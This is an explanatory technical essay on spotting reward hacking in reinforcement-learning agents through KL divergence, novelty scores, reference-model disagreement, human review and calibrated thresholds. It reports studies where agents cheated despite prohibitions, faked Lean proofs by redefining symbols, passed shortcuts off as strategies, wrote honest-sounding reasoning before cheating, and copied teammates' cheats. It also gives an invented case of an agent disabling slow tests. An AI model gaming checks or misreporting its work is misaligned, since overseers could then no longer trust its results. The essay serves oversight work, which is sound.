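A developer measures total KL divergence by adding up the log-probability differences between the agent and the reference over each whole episode, then averaging the totals. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as the expected evidence that the agent rather than the reference produced the actions. At 5 nats the evidence favors the agent by about 150 to 1, and at 20 nats by almost 500 million to 1.

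Under the KL bound, a one-in-a-million harm can become certain once this total reaches 13.8 nats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adjusting the penalty to keep the divergence near 6, and treats a value above 15 as a sign of reward hacking. These figures are reasonable for a single response, but the total for a long task can exceed 15 when nothing is wrong.

A high total KL divergence may be harmless, because the measure treats all departures alike, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. Divergence can also stay within its limit while an agent exploits a learned reward. The reward rises as this happens, so the two curves developers usually watch, reward and divergence, show nothing wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that only a separate evaluation reveals the problem, and that developers often skip it or run it only on the final checkpoint.

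A penalty may guarantee little, as an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute shows. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming problems with three planted loopholes. The instructions described the loopholes and prohibited their use. All four models learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths tested (β of 0, 0.005 and 0.02). A low total also doesn't prove that a developer used a penalty, because training can stay fairly close to the starting model without one, as *RL's Razor* found.

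The total does not show where a departure happened, but a developer can find out by comparing the agent's and the reference's probabilities for each action. Someone can then read the commands that the agent was likely to issue and the reference was not. A low probability under the reference alone is a poor guide. A command that creates a file with a random 12-letter name has a probability of about 1 in 10^17, even if any engineer might have typed it, but the agent's probability for that particular name is just as low. Even a command that stands out in the comparison may simply be a good idea that people seldom have.

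Performance above the best demonstrator is easy to measure if people have done the same tasks. Cohen and colleagues cite several theoretical arguments that extremely high reward is a warning sign, because the surest ways to get it may involve ignoring what the reward leaves out or taking control of the reward. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes a less drastic case, in which Google DeepMind's agents were working on mathematical proofs that the proof checker Lean verified. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. Soon afterward, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

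An agent can outperform its best demonstrators without leaving the protected range by doing reliably what people manage only sometimes. To tell whether it has left the range, a developer can check its successful attempts for steps to which the reference model assigns low probability. If there are none, the agent is probably just more consistent than the demonstrators.

### Is the situation new?

To measure how novel a situation is, a developer uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers, then calculates its distance from the situations in the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features.

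Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, applied this distance to responses instead of situations. They built a reward model that discards information unrelated to human preference, then compared the agent's responses with the reference's in that model's internal representation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward were outliers, while the agent's normal responses stayed near the reference's. They propose measuring severity by the share of the agent's responses that fall so far out that fewer than 1% of the reference's should lie there. A share of 1% is therefore no cause for concern, but 10% would be. The method requires their reward model, and GPT-4 decided which responses counted as exploits, so the measure could also miss exploits that GPT-4 overlooked.

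A distance measure can also miss an important difference. Deleting data is routine on a test server and disastrous on a live one, yet the two servers may differ by only one word in a file name. Similarly, after KataGo's developer trained it against the original trick, small changes to the arrangement of stones were enough to defeat it again.

Another sign is that offline tests stop predicting live results. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to operate phone apps and websites from screenshots. Their offline test shows the agent a recorded screen and checks whether it picks the action that a demonstrator took. A live test lets the agent carry out the whole task. The researchers prove that

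```
live success  ≥  1 − H · C · ( 1 − M − η )
```

Here H is the number of steps, M is the offline score, and η is the probability that the agent takes a valid action other than the demonstrator's. C measures novelty as the largest ratio, across all screens, of how often the agent reaches a screen to how often it appears in the recordings. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the agent picks the demonstrated action 97% of the time and another valid one 1% of the time. If C is 1, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. If C is 4, the guarantee falls to 20%, and if C is 5, there is no guarantee, although the offline score is the same in all three cases. A KL penalty helps because it limits how large C can get.

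In the experiments, the training reward rose almost identically with and without a small penalty. Without it, however, both offline and live performance deteriorated while the reward kept rising. The researchers then compared offline and live scores across checkpoints:

| Training | Correlation of offline and live scores | Correlation of their ranks |
|---|---|---|
| With KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
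| Without KL penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The reported significance levels imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group, so the difference could still be due to chance, though it matches the theorem's prediction. The penalty also seems to have helped performance. The smallest model completed 21.7% of live phone tasks without a penalty, 25.2% at a strength of 0.001, and 20.0% at 0.05. The test has just over a hundred tasks, so these gaps amount to a few tasks. Still, a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen no reason to keep the penalty.

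An agent's reasoning can also stop depending on the situation, in which case the agent will treat a new problem like an old one. Developers often track entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's output is, because a sharp fall suggests that the agent has settled on a few stock responses. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *RAGEN-v2* (2026), split this variety into two parts:

```
total variety  =  variety for a given input  +  mutual information with the input
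```

Mutual information measures how much can be learned from the reasoning about which input produced it. Suppose a coding agent receives four kinds of bug report and has two plans for each, making eight different plans, all equally common. The total entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of which 0.69 is entropy for a given report and 1.39 is mutual information. If the agent instead picks one of eight stock plans at random whatever the report, total entropy is still 2.08 nats, but mutual information is zero. Entropy for a given report has tripled, which looks healthy, but the agent no longer uses the report to choose a plan.

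The researchers estimated mutual information by having the model calculate the probability of each piece of reasoning under every input in a batch, then counting how often the true input gave the highest probability. With 64 inputs, chance would give 1.6%. In training runs on puzzles and other tasks, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Mutual information is therefore a useful early warning but a weak predictor by itself.

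Tighter anchoring would be the wrong response to this failure. Changing the strength of the KL penalty affected entropy more than mutual information and rarely improved results. *RAGEN-v2* attributes the failure partly to the penalty. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the reward gives training little direction, and the penalty, which acts the same way on every input, dominates.

### Is the reference still a good guide?

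If several models of human behavior fit the recorded data equally well but predict different behavior in a new case, the data doesn't determine what people would do there. To check for this, a developer can train several reference models on different samples of the data and compare the probabilities they give to each action. If four of five models give about 0.1% to deleting a database table and the fifth gives 20%, averaging them hides the difference behind an unremarkable figure of about 4%.

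Disagreement between models is a natural cue to ask a person for help, as the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does. Its main weakness is that models trained on similar data can all be wrong in the same way. For example, they might all rate Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher as acceptable. Models can also word the same action differently, so it is better to compare their commands than their tokens. Each extra model also adds to the computing bill.

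A gap between proxy reward and human review is closer to what the developer cares about. People review a random sample of the agent's work without seeing its score, and the developer compares their verdicts with the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking through a similar comparison. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference's behavior, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference's. In their traffic example, average speed is a fair measure of good traffic as long as cars drive the way people do. A developer can therefore recalculate the correlation between proxy scores and reviewers' verdicts on the agent's current behavior and watch whether it falls.

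To detect reward hacking, reviewers need the transcript, the grader's code, a record of how the grader reached its result, and the setup of the environment. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model as a reviewer, giving it only the task, the transcript and the result. The model judged correctly whether a run involved reward hacking 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. It missed most real exploits and flagged most honest runs.

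An agent may still be trying to cheat even when the gap is small. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined 1,300 very long coding runs and found at least one step resembling an exploit in 13.8% of them. In 10.2% of runs, the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks. The checks caught every bypass that the audit identified, so none earned a reward. The audit could find only exploits that left traces, so these rates are lower bounds. Review is also slow to reveal rare harms. People would have to review about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 10,000.

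The remaining sign is that experts can't explain or check the agent's solutions. A developer can measure the share of sampled solutions that two experts fail to explain within a set time. If experts can't understand a solution, it probably has no human precedent. But an unexplained solution may be brilliant, as AlphaGo's Move 37 was, and an automatic check can sometimes replace an explanation. A computer-checked proof is correct even if nobody understands it, provided the checker tested the intended statement. In DeepMind's experiment, the text of the theorem stayed the same while its meaning changed, so people still had to confirm what the agents had proved.

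The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which two automated judges agreed that an agent had used a planted shortcut. In 43% of them, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Tighter anchoring may make such explanations less informative. In two pairs of runs that differed only in the penalty, Golechha and colleagues found that the more strongly anchored model more often wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Two comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who tightens the anchor shouldn't take more honest-sounding reasoning as proof that the model cheats less.

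### When other agents set the precedent

Anchoring relies on human precedent, but an agent in a team also reads what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how much this matters in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to write code to fool the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

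The table gives results from separate experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94–96% |

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest teammate helped most when it came before the system accepted the cheat. With the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

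The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit also didn't always persist. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest code could never pass, so the results don't show how often such cascades start in ordinary work.

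The models' weights never changed, so a developer who had measured each agent alone before deployment would have seen no warning. Measuring KL divergence during deployment might not help either, because a reference model that reads the same record may also continue the pattern. Suppose the reference would cheat 5% of the time without the record and 60% with it, and the agent cheats 94% of the time. The divergence on this choice is 2.6 nats if the reference doesn't see the record but only 0.3 if it does. Calculating the divergence both ways would show how much of the precedent comes from other agents.

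In a similar case outside controlled experiments, an OpenAI agent used exploits suggested by other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation includes the agent's reasoning in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, but cautions that agents would probably not have found the message board involved unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the behavior spread. In DeepMind's experiment, the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Vaid suggests that a system should label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

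### Five readings from a coding agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs and retrains it every month, with test results as the reward. Before launch, engineers reviewed all of the agent's work for a month and recorded the normal range for each of five readings. Each month since, they have reviewed 200 randomly chosen fixes that passed the tests. The numbers are invented.

| Reading | Normal range | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
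|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median KL divergence per task (nats) | 8–16 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| Tasks with a command that the agent favored and the reference almost never issues | up to 3% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Tasks unusually far from the training data | up to 2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Fixes that passed the tests but failed review | up to 6% | 4% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Fixes that two engineers could not explain | up to 3% | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

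By month 3 every reading is outside its range, but each has a possible innocent explanation. Longer tasks could have raised the divergence. The unusual commands might come from a new software tool, and the unfamiliar tasks from a new customer. Failed reviews rose from 8 to 17 out of 200, which would happen about one time in sixteen if nothing had changed. The fixes that nobody could explain might have been for harder bugs.

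The company learns more by checking whether the signs appear in the same tasks. In month 3, 20 of the 200 reviewed fixes contained an unusual command. Reviewers rejected 11 of those 20, but only 6 of the other 180. If unusual commands were unrelated to bad fixes, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a hundred million. The other fixes failed review about as often as in month 1, so the whole increase in rejections comes from tasks in which the agent departed from the reference. The engineers read the 11 rejected fixes with unusual commands and find that 9 changed a setting so that the slowest tests no longer ran.

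The company should act when departures from the reference earn full reward but fail human review on the same tasks. It should immediately require a person to approve any fix that contains such a command, repair the check, and return to tighter anchoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends going back to the last clean checkpoint and doubling β. In the exact solution to the penalized objective, doubling β reduces a hundredfold increase in the odds of cheating over an honest fix to a tenfold one, so the check would still need repair.

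If the unusual commands had instead passed review as often as the rest, the company would have had a reason to leave the anchor unchanged, because the high divergence would have come from the agent finding better methods.

### Why thresholds need calibration

A threshold that suits one task can be useless for another. An alarm set at 15 nats might never go off for a chatbot but go off on every task for a coding agent that writes 10,000 tokens. Even within one task, the significance of a departure depends on how predictable the next token is. A small change in probability is unusual in the middle of a standard command, where the next token is nearly certain, but large changes are normal where many continuations are reasonable.

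Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* by comparing agents with slightly older versions of themselves. The typical size of the log-probability ratio grew roughly with the square root of the entropy at that point, so it about doubled when entropy quadrupled. A single cutoff therefore accepted noise where the model was confident and rejected useful exploration where it was uncertain. The exact rule may not hold for comparisons with a human reference, where the distances are greater, but a single cutoff should still cause the same problem.

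Watching more signs also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent readings has a 5% chance of leaving its range in a normal month, at least one will do so in 23% of months, and almost certainly at some point in a year. Raising an alarm only when two readings leave their ranges in the same month reduces false alarms to about 2% of months. The two should come from different premises, because readings that share a source are not independent. Total divergence and improbable commands, for example, are both calculated from the same pair of models, so they tend to rise together even when nothing is wrong.

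The right threshold also depends on how much harm an error would do. Deleting a database is far more harmful than naming a variable badly, so a company should review commands that destroy data at a much lower level of suspicion.

The company has to keep the baseline fixed after setting it. If it recalculated the normal range every month from the agent's latest work, the range would shift with the agent's behavior, just as a reset reference does. Nineteen nats would look high against the launch data but might look ordinary against data from month 2. When the tasks themselves change, engineers should set a new baseline from work that people have reviewed, not from the agent's current behavior.

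### Who can measure what

A developer can in principle measure every sign if it has kept the reference model. Customers of a closed model don't have the reference model, but they can still compare the agent's work with human review, count the solutions that nobody can explain, and measure how much new tasks differ from their earlier ones. They may be able to judge results better than the developer, because they know what they wanted.

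When a developer releases both models, outside auditors can also compare how often each one cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test of reward hacking in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The training changed many things at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looser anchoring, but it helps auditors decide what to investigate.

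Even a government institute can lack such access. Golechha and colleagues wanted to reproduce Anthropic's findings on reward hacking but had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. They used open models instead, including the Olmo series, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage. They could study the mechanism this way but couldn't find out how far Claude itself had moved.

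Auditors could also use an open model as a substitute reference. The result would reflect every difference between the two models, not just the changes from reinforcement learning, so auditors could learn much only from how it changed over time. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret could instead run the original reference on transcripts chosen by the auditor and share the probabilities. The auditor would then need a way to confirm that the developer had used the right model.
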